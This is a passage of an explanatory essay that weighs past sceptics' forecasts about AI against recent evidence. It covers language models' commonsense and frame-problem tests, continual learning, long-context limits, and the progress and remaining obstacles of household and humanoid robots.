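Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was easy to mark but didn't measure common sense. They blamed themselves for assuming that a machine must do a task by the same method people use. Dreyfus made that assumption about bodies and Kassan about knowledge bases. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as having a machine read a long document and answer open questions in its own words. Language models now do this routinely, and they can also explain their reading of a pronoun. An explanation can be wrong about how the model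 reached its answer, but the models can clearly do more than resolve pronouns.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

Winograd's sentences contain everything the reader needs except some general knowledge. The frame problem is worse when nobody mentions the fact that matters.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 models to act as a city guide and direct someone to a library. The prompt listed ten facts, including mimosa in bloom, a building that might collapse and delays at the station. The models had to pick out the facts that affected the route, then revise the route when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to go to a museum. Several models from leading companies did consistently well. But the prompt had already reduced the world to ten facts, which is much of what Dreyfus accused the designers of Pengi of doing.

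A question that spread on social media in February 2026 was a better test. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly every time.

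A model could also get it right by luck, if it recommended driving whatever the reason for the trip. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions each. In one version an unstated fact rules out the easy option, and in the other a tiny change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, makes the easy option fine. They measured

selectivity = (how often the model takes the harder option when it has to) − (how often it does so when it needn't)

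A model that always takes the harder option scores zero, and so does one that never takes it.

| | Takes the harder option when it has to | Takes it when it needn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. Even so, one model matched them and nine did worse. The models mostly erred by being too cautious. When they missed the hidden fact, it was usually that some object had to be present, such as the car at a car wash.

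The researchers also took seven models whose probabilities they could read and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of them favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made driving more likely at every distance, but it didn't rule out walking the way it would for a person. The seventh model always chose driving, apparently because it had only a weak tendency to choose walking in the first place.

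Dreyfus could fairly have cited this result. Anyone who has washed a car knows where the car has to be, but text rarely mentions it because it is too obvious. *ProRAC* (2025) reports related trouble with the narrower frame problem of tracking what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. But the systems that made these errors usually get such things right, and stronger models have come out since both studies.

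Dreyfus's premise, that storing facts does not tell a program which of them are relevant, is *true*. His conclusion is *partly true*. Programs with no body now respond sensibly to most situations that people describe to them in words, so that did not require a body like ours. But they still don't respond sensibly to every situation, and a description in words leaves out most of what a robot in a kitchen would have to deal with.

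### Learning after training

The difference on Chatham's list that has held up best is that brains change as they are used. A company normally fixes a language model's parameters before releasing it. The model may infer on Monday how a customer likes reports laid out, but its parameters don't change, so that information is unavailable on Tuesday unless someone has saved the conversation and feeds it back in. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes this as a modern frame problem, because the world and its vocabulary change while the model stays tied to its training data.

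Companies could keep training a model on what it encounters, but new learning tends to overwrite old. A network with two weights is enough to show why:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Suppose the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. It then has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so only *w*₁ affects the error, and training raises it to 3. But now the network answers 4 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both examples, but training on the new one alone leaves *w*₂ at 1. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which takes a lot of computation when the old examples are most of the web.

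Recent methods reduce the damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts, then tested it on general questions it could already answer before the training. Ordinary training cut its score on those questions by 89 per cent. The researchers then gave the model a large table of memory slots, searched by content, and changed only the slots the model used much more for the new facts than for other text. It learned as much, and its score on the old questions fell by 11 per cent.

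Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), they report that it could then answer 47 per cent of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues instead used a copy of the model with a worked example in its prompt to teach a copy without one. The model learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Both papers report experiments on only a few tasks, which are a long way from an assistant that learns on the job for a year.

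Developers mostly work around the problem by putting more text into the context window, which can now hold several novels. But *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models used a fact better when it was near the beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle.

The attention formula suggests one reason why length itself is a problem. The longer the text, the more sharply the network has to separate what is relevant from what isn't. In the earlier example, the cat's match scored 2 after the division by √*d*, which gave it most of the result against two other words. Against a thousand words that each scored 0, it would get less than 1 per cent. It would need a score of 8.3 to get 80 per cent, and 15.2 to get the same share against a million such words.

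Finding the right passage is harder when the question and the answer share no words. For *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text, such as one about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden itself, much as Chatham's reader gets from "fox" to huntsmen. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent with short texts to 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models' scores fell by more than half.

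The other common solution is to let the model keep notes. A software agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can write to files and search them later. People do something similar. Chatham described experiments by Jeremy Wolfe in which people who answered hundreds of questions about the same shapes on a screen still looked at the screen each time instead of relying on memory. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that combining this kind of memory with a feature that clears old material out of the context window improved its agents' performance on an internal test by 39 per cent. Clearing old material alone improved it by 29 per cent.

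Notes also go out of date, which brings back the problem that Dreyfus began with. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley gave agents a long series of facts in which later ones replaced earlier ones, then asked questions that required combining several current facts. Every memory system they tried scored below 10 per cent.

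## What can robots do now that they could not do in 2005?

Apart from driverless cars, the programs scored so far take in and produce text, sound or pictures. A robot doing housework also has to move things without dropping or breaking them. In the mid-2000s people doubted such robots as much as they doubted machine vision or speech recognition, and they had good reason to, given how robots performed at the time.

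### What sceptics said about robots

Kassan summed up the history of computer-controlled robots as grand visions and promising early results, followed by "a half-century of stagnation and disappointment" and more grand promises. His main example was Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its makers wanted it to show the intelligence of a six-month-old and eventually that of a two-year-old. Kassan wrote that it never behaved like a typical six-month-old. He argued that even a robot that perfectly imitated a two-year-old would not develop adult intelligence, because it would lack the human brain that lets a toddler grow into an adult.

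He also rejected the more modest claim that some robots had reached the level of insects. He thought it sounded plausible only because few people know how sophisticated insect behaviour is.

Some people in the robot industry were pessimistic too. Network World's *A robot in your future?* (2005) reported from a conference where Joe Engelberger, who had sold General Motors the first industrial robot arm in 1962, said he was "surprised and disappointed" that robots were not yet part of daily life. Greg Doherty of the farm equipment maker John Deere described trials of a robotic mower that mistook tall grass for a brick wall. He said robots could not yet model their surroundings in real time, handle objects, avoid obstacles or recognise speech, and would not be able to for decades. Paolo Pirjanian of the company Evolution Robotics did not expect a stand-alone, multifunction household robot "anytime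 soon".

Homes had the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that had sold 1.5 million units in under four years, but almost no other home robots had followed it. MIT Technology Review's *Will Home Robots Ever Clean Up?* said that robots in every home seemed further away than when the Roomba first went on sale.

The best-known optimist was Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft. In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) compared robotics with the computer industry of the 1970s and expected robots to become a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life. An illustration showed a home PC directing robots that mowed the lawn, cleaned the floor and folded the laundry. Gates gave no date, and admitted that even telling an open door from a window could be "devilishly tricky" for a robot. A researcher replied on the Conscious Robots blog, in a post also titled *A Robot in Every Home*, that robots were a reality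 in manufacturing but that homes were "another story".

### Twenty-five minutes per towel

The laundry robot existed in a laboratory three years later. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) describes how a team at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot called the PR2 to fold towels from a heap. This is harder than work on a car assembly line, where a robot finds each part in the same place, because a crumpled towel hardly ever has the same shape twice. The PR2 lifted a towel and turned it slowly in front of two cameras to look for two adjacent corners. Once it held both corners, folding the towel was routine.

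The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, on towels it had not handled before, though 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. But it took nearly 25 minutes per towel, according to Shakespeare in *Robots as domestic servants?*, and cost $400,000. Computation took up much of that time. Matching the pixels of two images took two or three seconds, and the computer had to compare so many views that finding one corner could take five minutes.

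Walking robots were more advanced. Honda (2005) announced a version of its humanoid ASIMO, 130 centimetres tall, that ran at 6 kilometres an hour and walked at 2.7, or 1.6 when carrying a one-kilogram load. It could receive visitors in an office, but it located and identified them by a card they carried.

ASIMO worked indoors, whereas BigDog, a four-legged robot with a petrol engine, could cross mud, snow and rubble. *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quadruped Robot*, by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, reports a 10-kilometre hike in two and a half hours and a climb up a 35-degree slope of loose stones. BigDog kept its own balance, but a person usually steered it by radio, and it could not get up after a fall. In the 1980s and 1990s, some of the same engineers had worked on robots that drew their power through hoses from a laboratory pump, so the claim of "stagnation" was already wrong about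 walking, at least.

### From an instruction to a movement

The Berkeley team had to work out for the robot that corners were what mattered. Many researchers now use a *vision-language-action model* instead, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American company Physical Intelligence.

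When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, one network breaks the task into smaller steps and outputs the next one, such as "open the fridge door". Because the words don't specify how to grip the handle, a second network generates pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, one for each camera. The main network then takes in the step, the pictures, recent camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints. It has about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion of them started out in Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text, so the robot doesn't have to learn from scratch what a fridge looks like.

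A smaller part of the network, with 860 million parameters, produces a short stretch of movement. For the laundry robot in *ALOE* (2026), each stretch covers 50 moments, with 14 numbers per moment to control the two arms and their grippers, so the network puts out 700 numbers at a time. The robot carries out only the first five moments before it takes new images and computes another stretch, so if the cloth slips, the next stretch starts from the cloth's new position.

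There is usually more than one good way to move, which makes the calculation harder than it sounds. Suppose half the people who demonstrated a task reached past a mug 10 centimetres to its left and the other half 10 centimetres to its right. A network trained to keep its average error small would choose the middle and hit the mug. π0.7 avoids this with a method called *flow matching*. In training, the computer blends a demonstrated movement *a* with random numbers *z*:

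*x* = (1 − *s*) × *z* + *s* × *a*

Here *s* is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction *a* − *z* from the blend *x*. To produce a new movement, the computer starts with random numbers and shifts them a little at a time in the direction the network predicts. At first that direction points towards the middle. But if the random numbers lean slightly left, the blend looks more like one made from a left-hand demonstration, so the later shifts go further left. The arm therefore passes the mug on one side or the other.

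### Learning from people and from falls

Most of the training examples come from people who steer a robot's arms through a task while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then makes the robot more likely to produce the recorded movements when given the same images and instruction. The amount of demonstration needed varies a lot. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 16 minutes of demonstrations for picking up fruit and six and a half hours for folding clothes.

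*DeMaVLA* (2026) collected 37 hours of robot data on folding four kinds of item, starting with 21.9 hours on shirts and ending with 3 hours on towels. Towels are simpler than shirts, but the paper also credits what the robot had already learned about folding. Some of the data came from letting the robot try to fold and recording how to correct its mistakes.

π0.7 learns from bad attempts as well. People score each recording from 1 to 5 for quality and mark the mistakes, and these labels become part of the network's instructions. Without them, it would learn a blend of good and clumsy movements. With them, an operator can ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

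A robot can also improve by trial and error. The robot in *ALOE* started from 150 demonstrations of folding a T-shirt and then practised. A neat fold scored zero, and the robot lost points if it closed its gripper on nothing, grabbed several layers at once, hit the table or ran out of time. Training on these scores favours the movements that lead to higher scores. This practice is slow because a person has to reset the clothes after every attempt.

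Many walking robots now learn in simulation. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the chip company NVIDIA had thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot practise at the same time, earning points for moving as instructed. After about twenty minutes of training, the copies could cross uneven ground, and the resulting neural network then controlled the real robot. Researchers usually vary the friction and the robot's weight during such training so that the network doesn't depend on inaccurate details of the simulation.

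### What makers choose to show

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can make espresso, fold laundry, peel vegetables and take out a rubbish bag without extra training for each task. It also folded T-shirts with a type of robot it had never controlled for any laundry task, and did as well as expert human operators using that robot for the task for the first time. However, the operators had to control robot arms, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand.

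π0.7 also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it one step at a time. The researchers can then train the network that chooses the steps on a record of the coaching, so that the robot no longer needs a coach. The company chose all these tasks and ran the tests itself, so the results are better evidence of what the robot can do on suitable tasks than of how often it would fail on others.

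### What happens on shared tests

The highest scores come from simulations. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and 88 per cent on the 50 tasks of another set, RoboTwin. But *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, found that models that had scored over 90 per cent on the original LIBERO tasks could drop to zero after changes to details such as the objects, their starting positions and the wording of the instructions. This suggests that the models had largely memorised the tasks.

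Tests on real robots are usually small. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports success rates of 92.5 per cent on short, familiar tasks and 82.5 per cent on longer tasks under unfamiliar conditions, with ten runs of each task. With ten runs, a measured rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

The figures for longer tasks also include partial credit. Clearing a table, for instance, had three steps, each worth a third of a point. The robot scored 86.6 per cent, which corresponds to 26 of the 30 steps over ten runs. It missed the other four steps in between two and four of the runs, so it cleared the whole table only six to eight times out of ten.

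Many of these tests use familiar objects in new positions. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead* acknowledges this and doesn't claim that its robot could fold clothes it had never seen. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), researchers gave their robot 400 demonstrations of each task, then also tested it with towels of a new colour and material and with a paper cup in place of a pen holder. This is a useful test, but the changes are much smaller than those a robot would face in a stranger's kitchen.

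Laboratories that test outsiders' models on the laboratory's own robots offer a fairer comparison. *RoboFolDeX* (2026) describes several, including RoboChallenge, which has 30 real tabletop tasks. When it opened in late 2025, the best model, an earlier relative of π0.7, succeeded in about 43 per cent of attempts. By January 2026 a Chinese model, Spirit v1.5, had just passed 50 per cent. The best models of late 2026 probably do better, but both scores are far below what the same kind of model scores in simulation.

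Robots fold laundry much faster than they used to. *SpeedFolding* (2022) describes a robot that learned from 4,300 actions to fold a garment in under two minutes on average, with a success rate of 93 per cent. The paper reports 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems, including Berkeley's. A practised person needs well under half a minute per garment, while *DeMaVLA* still allowed its robot five minutes per item in 2026. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* concluded in 2025 that people were still better at this chore, "but maybe not for long".

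General housework combines all these skills over a longer period. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested programs on 50 household jobs in a realistic simulation, where the robot had to move between rooms and handle objects. The winners, Ilia Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished jobs.

Walking robots have improved most. In April 2025 the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor won in about 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. It averaged roughly 25 kilometres an hour, four times ASIMO's top speed.

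### Who pays for robots

More than five million industrial robots are at work worldwide, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most are arms that repeat programmed movements, as they did in 2005. Humanoids are far rarer. The market research firm Counterpoint, cited by the news site HumanoidMegaHub, puts shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far. Even if all of these worked in factories, they would add less than 1 per cent to the total.

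*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) says that most humanoid robots are still in laboratories and showrooms. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. In *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (China Daily, 2026), executives of AgiBot, the largest maker, said that 2026 was the year the industry would move from proving its technology to selling it on a large scale. Shipment figures support that claim better than the work the robots do.

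Some humanoid robots work in factories. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in over 1,250 hours of running. That is about 72 parts an hour, on one task at one plant. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots in Chinese garment factories that separate pieces of fabric, which requires gripping the cloth firmly enough to hold it without distorting it.

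The logistics company GXO may deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

The best evidence of skilled handling in paid work comes from a non-humanoid warehouse robot. *Stow* (Hudson et al., 2025), a paper from Amazon, describes how the robot pushes items into crowded fabric shelves, making room among the items already there. It had done this more than 500,000 times, and it matched people in speed and in how tightly it packed.

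Homes have changed least. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, and robots also mow lawns, but a humanoid that does chores may still need a person to operate it. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, 1X's $20,000 household humanoid. An employee in a virtual reality headset steered it through every chore, and it still took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to let its robots do more on their own as they learned, with remote operators helping when they couldn't manage a task.

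### Four skills, four scores

| Skill | Mid-2000s and 2010 | By late 2026 | Did it stay out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2.7 km/h indoors; rough ground with a person steering | Half-marathon in about 50 minutes; networks trained for uneven ground | No |
| Grasping | Mostly known parts in known places | Human speed at one warehouse job; about half of varied table-top tasks in early 2026 | Partly |
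| Folding | Nearly 25 minutes per towel | Under two minutes per garment, 93% success | No, though people are still faster |
| General housework | Vacuuming | 26% on simulated chores in 2025; remote help in a real home | Yes, so far |

Doherty's premise about the robots of 2005 is *true*, and his conclusion is *partly true*. Speech recognition became good well within two decades, and driverless taxis were modelling their surroundings and avoiding obstacles by 2020. But handling objects took about as long as he said, and robots still do it reliably only in some settings. Pirjanian's doubt about household robots with several functions is *true so far*, since the machines people can buy either do one or two chores or rely on human help.

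Kassan's premise is *partly true*. Cog fell short, and he was right to doubt that robots matched insects, which find food, escape predators and move through places no engineer has prepared. But legged robots had made real progress, and five driverless cars had crossed a desert the year before his essay appeared. His forecast that the quest would prove futile is also *partly true* for robots. Some robots can now follow spoken instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no six-month-old can do, and they reached this ability without first behaving like a baby. But no robot can yet do everything around the house that an ordinary adult can.

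## Which reasons for expecting slow progress in robots still hold?

Robots can now walk well and fold laundry slowly, but they can't look after a home. People who expect that to change slowly give five main reasons. Each could be either a delay that present methods will overcome with enough time and money, or a barrier that they can't overcome at all.

### Moravec's paradox

The oldest reason comes from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a passage quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Seeing and moving draw on a billion years of experience built into the brain, and people are so good at both that they don't notice the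 difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it seems hard only because people haven't mastered it yet.

Erdil (2024) gives an example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box round every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

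*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the idea on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones are hopeless. If there were 100 tasks of each of these kinds, 100 that were easy only for people and 100 that were easy only for machines, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers looked only at the last two groups, every task that was easy for people would be hard for machines, and vice versa, so the paradox would seem to hold perfectly.

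This is a good objection to the popular version, in which whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. Erdil claims only that difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to difficulty for machines, and the 400 tasks fit that claim. But this weaker claim is no reason to expect slow progress in robots, only a reason not to judge a robot's task by how easy people find it.

The evolutionary explanation, that older skills are harder to build, fits progress since 1988 poorly. Moravec named two such skills, perception and mobility, and machines now recognise objects and speech well and have run a half-marathon faster than any person. They lag in using hands, but if the explanation were right, they should have mastered hands first, because animals had eyes and legs hundreds of millions of years before any had hands like ours.

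Moravec may still have been right that physical skill takes more computation than it seems to. The American company Generalist trained robot models of several sizes on the same kind of data. According to its paper *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Language researchers had seen a similar stall only in models with around ten million parameters. But seven billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026, so a shortage of computing power probably isn't holding robots back.

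The paradox therefore mainly describes the order in which things happened, and is at most a reason to expect delay. Someone could test the popular version by drawing tasks at random from a list that no AI researcher compiled, such as official job descriptions, and rating how hard each is for people and for machines. If the tasks that people find easy were no harder for machines than the rest, the popular version would be false.

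### A hundred thousand years of data

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the same facts to a shortage of data. Nobody posts instructions online for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words. This explanation fits the history better than the evolutionary one, since vision and speech recognition improved once researchers had large collections of labelled pictures and transcribed recordings.

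Language models had far more data to learn from than robots do. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. There is no comparable public stock of robot data. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what a large model of text and images learns from. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of experience and had taken nearly a year to collect, so at that rate robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

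Data collection sped up within months. By November 2025 Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and was adding over 10,000 hours, more than a year of experience, every week. Other companies have built large collections too. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used data from real two-armed robots, while *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) relied on portable recording devices that people use without a robot. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the largest of these collections, which consists of video from people's own viewpoint with tracking of their heads and hands.

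| Collection | Hours | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data for a large model of text and images, by Goldberg's estimate | 876 million | Text and pictures |
| Largest robot dataset in August 2025, according to Goldberg | About 8,800 | Robots |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, January 2026 | About 20,000 | Robots of nine types |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, July 2026 | Over 100,000 | People using portable devices |
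| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | People wearing recording devices |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million, a tenth of it public | People wearing cameras |

If human movements count, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 900 in fifteen months. Ten more doublings would close it. An unnamed expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 876 million hours would cost roughly 75 to 100 billion dollars. The largest technology companies together spent several times as much on data centres and equipment in 2025.

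Most of the new hours come from people, though, whereas Goldberg was counting video matched with a robot's own motor commands. There are four main ways to get similar data.

Remote operation produces recordings that fit the robot exactly, but every hour of recording takes an hour of a robot's and an operator's time. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem useful for training.

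Simulation is much cheaper and has worked very well for walking. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on friction, small changes of shape and exactly where two surfaces meet. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulators are improving. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA software that models cables, cloth and how a strawberry deforms in a robot's grip.

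YouTube has about 35,000 years of video of people, by Goldberg's count. But a flat picture makes it hard to work out exactly where the fingers are in space, so companies have started attaching trackers to people's hands. O'Shei points out that even these recordings lack the forces and the sense of touch.

Robots can also collect data while doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. But nobody will deploy a robot until it is useful, and data from sorting parcels does little to prepare a robot for work in a kitchen. Goldberg suggests starting with narrow jobs, using conventional engineering wherever learning isn't reliable enough, and expanding into related jobs as the data build up.

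There is now fair evidence that more data help in a predictable way. Generalist found that a robot model's error on a new set of tasks follows a power law:

error = (*D*₀ ÷ *D*)^α

*D* is the amount of data used in the first, general stage of training, and *D*₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.2, each tenfold increase in data would cut the remaining error by 37 per cent. The error is the difference between the movements the model predicts and those a person made, but the company also found that success rates on real robots rose with more data.

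*EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people and found that performance on real robots improved steadily with more video, with no sign of levelling off. According to NVIDIA, going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. EconoTimes notes that the training also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, so the models didn't learn from human video alone.

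Robots also need less data for each new task than they used to. Docca reports that GR00T 2, an NVIDIA model trained partly on the new human recordings, succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 per cent after five. NVIDIA tested its own model, but the results suggest that general training can replace much of the practice on individual tasks.

Collecting more hours of robot data won't fix everything. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) observes that most large datasets are built for variety, and that a robot can cope with many new objects and still move too imprecisely to do a delicate job. In a discussion published in Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, who co-founded a Chinese robotics company, said that driving 100 kilometres on an empty road may teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market crossing may expose conflicting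 readings from the car's laser sensor and camera. Peng also said that many data targets, such as a million hours, are converted from language models' token counts, so nobody can verify them.

That doubt also applies to Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap, since robots may need much less data than language models did, or a different kind. The shortage of data is a reason to expect delay, but a weaker one than it was in 2025. If a robot did unfamiliar housework as well as a person after a few million hours of training, that would show that robots never needed to close the gap. If results stopped improving even as companies collected ten times as much data, the shortage would no longer explain why robots lag.

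### Learning to handle things without touch

Rodney Brooks argues that extra video won't help if it leaves out what a robot most needs to know. He is objecting to companies such as Tesla and Figure, which plan to train humanoid robots on video of people at work. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such robots to match people at manual work within decades. Brooks has a stake in the question, because his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

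The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Muscles and tendons add information about force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she does this in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she drops a match, can't pick it up from the table, fumbles with another and takes about four times as long.

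Brooks then argues that machine learning worked so well for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record, store and transmit them, developed so that people could hear, see or read them elsewhere. Nobody has built anything comparable for touch, so machine learning has no large record of it to learn from.

The argument that intelligence needs a body is most plausible when applied to robots. Dreyfus applied it to understanding, but language models could do without bodies because they learned from the large amount that people with bodies had written about the world. People haven't written down how hard they press on a jar lid, though, and cameras don't record it directly.

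The experiment with numbed fingertips is weaker evidence than it seems. As one reader objected in a comment on the essay, the woman had learned to handle matches with a sense of touch and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot can learn without touch from the start. Another reader mentioned a woman born without touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and falls well short of what factory work requires. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel.

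Better evidence against Brooks came from a challenge set by his colleague Benjie Holson, a roboticist. In September 2025 Holson published fifteen everyday tasks for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more to solve. A robot from Physical Intelligence completed eleven of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson, who said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots, had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter required a sense of force. This robot had only cameras, but its wrist cameras show the rubber on its grippers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the network can infer the force from these images.

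Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52 per cent on the tasks it tried, after collecting less than nine hours of data for most of them. This shows that cameras can sometimes substitute for touch, but it does not refute Brooks, who was writing about the full range of human dexterity and had warned that a video of a robot doing one task is weak evidence that it can do others.

The remaining tasks suggest that the hand is as much of a problem as the missing data. The robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson also lists as unclaimed the task of taking a key and fitting it into a lock with only one hand. Most robot hands are still two jaws that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed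 fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are also delicate, expensive and far less advanced than cameras. Huxiu's summary of its discussion likewise attributes the shortage of touch data to the sensors rather than the models, and mentions one collection of 3,000 hours. That is a tiny amount compared with a million hours of video, though larger than anything Brooks described.

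Without touch, a robot with only cameras and a pair of jaws can't do some tasks, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag. For robots in general, the lack of touch should only delay progress, because nothing prevents engineers from making better fingers and sensors. Holson's second set of tasks would be a good test of Brooks's view. It includes separating an egg yolk with the shell, throwing a yo-yo and sorting five playing cards while holding them. If robots with only ordinary cameras learned to do these tasks reliably, Brooks would be wrong about touch.

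Another hardware problem is that humanoid robots fall over. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it lands with about sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Wheels avoid most of this problem, and according to Huxiu, a wheeled base with a lift may be enough for over 95 per cent of the jobs robots are currently wanted for. The danger of falling is therefore a reason to expect fewer legged robots in homes, but not fewer home robots overall.

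### Twenty steps in a row

A chore such as clearing up after dinner consists of many steps. If one failed step ruins the chore and the steps are independent, their success rates multiply, as they did for Asirra's twelve photographs. A robot that succeeds at each of 20 steps 99 per cent of the time finishes the chore about 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it finishes only about 36 per cent of the time. To finish 99 times in 100, it can fail only about one step in 2,000.

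That sum assumes that the robot never recovers from a mistake. Suppose that it can notice and undo a fraction *r* of its failures, and then gets one more try. Each step now succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*

The table shows how often the robot would finish all 20 steps.

| Success on each step | No recovery | Undoes 6 failures in 10 | Undoes 9 failures in 10 |
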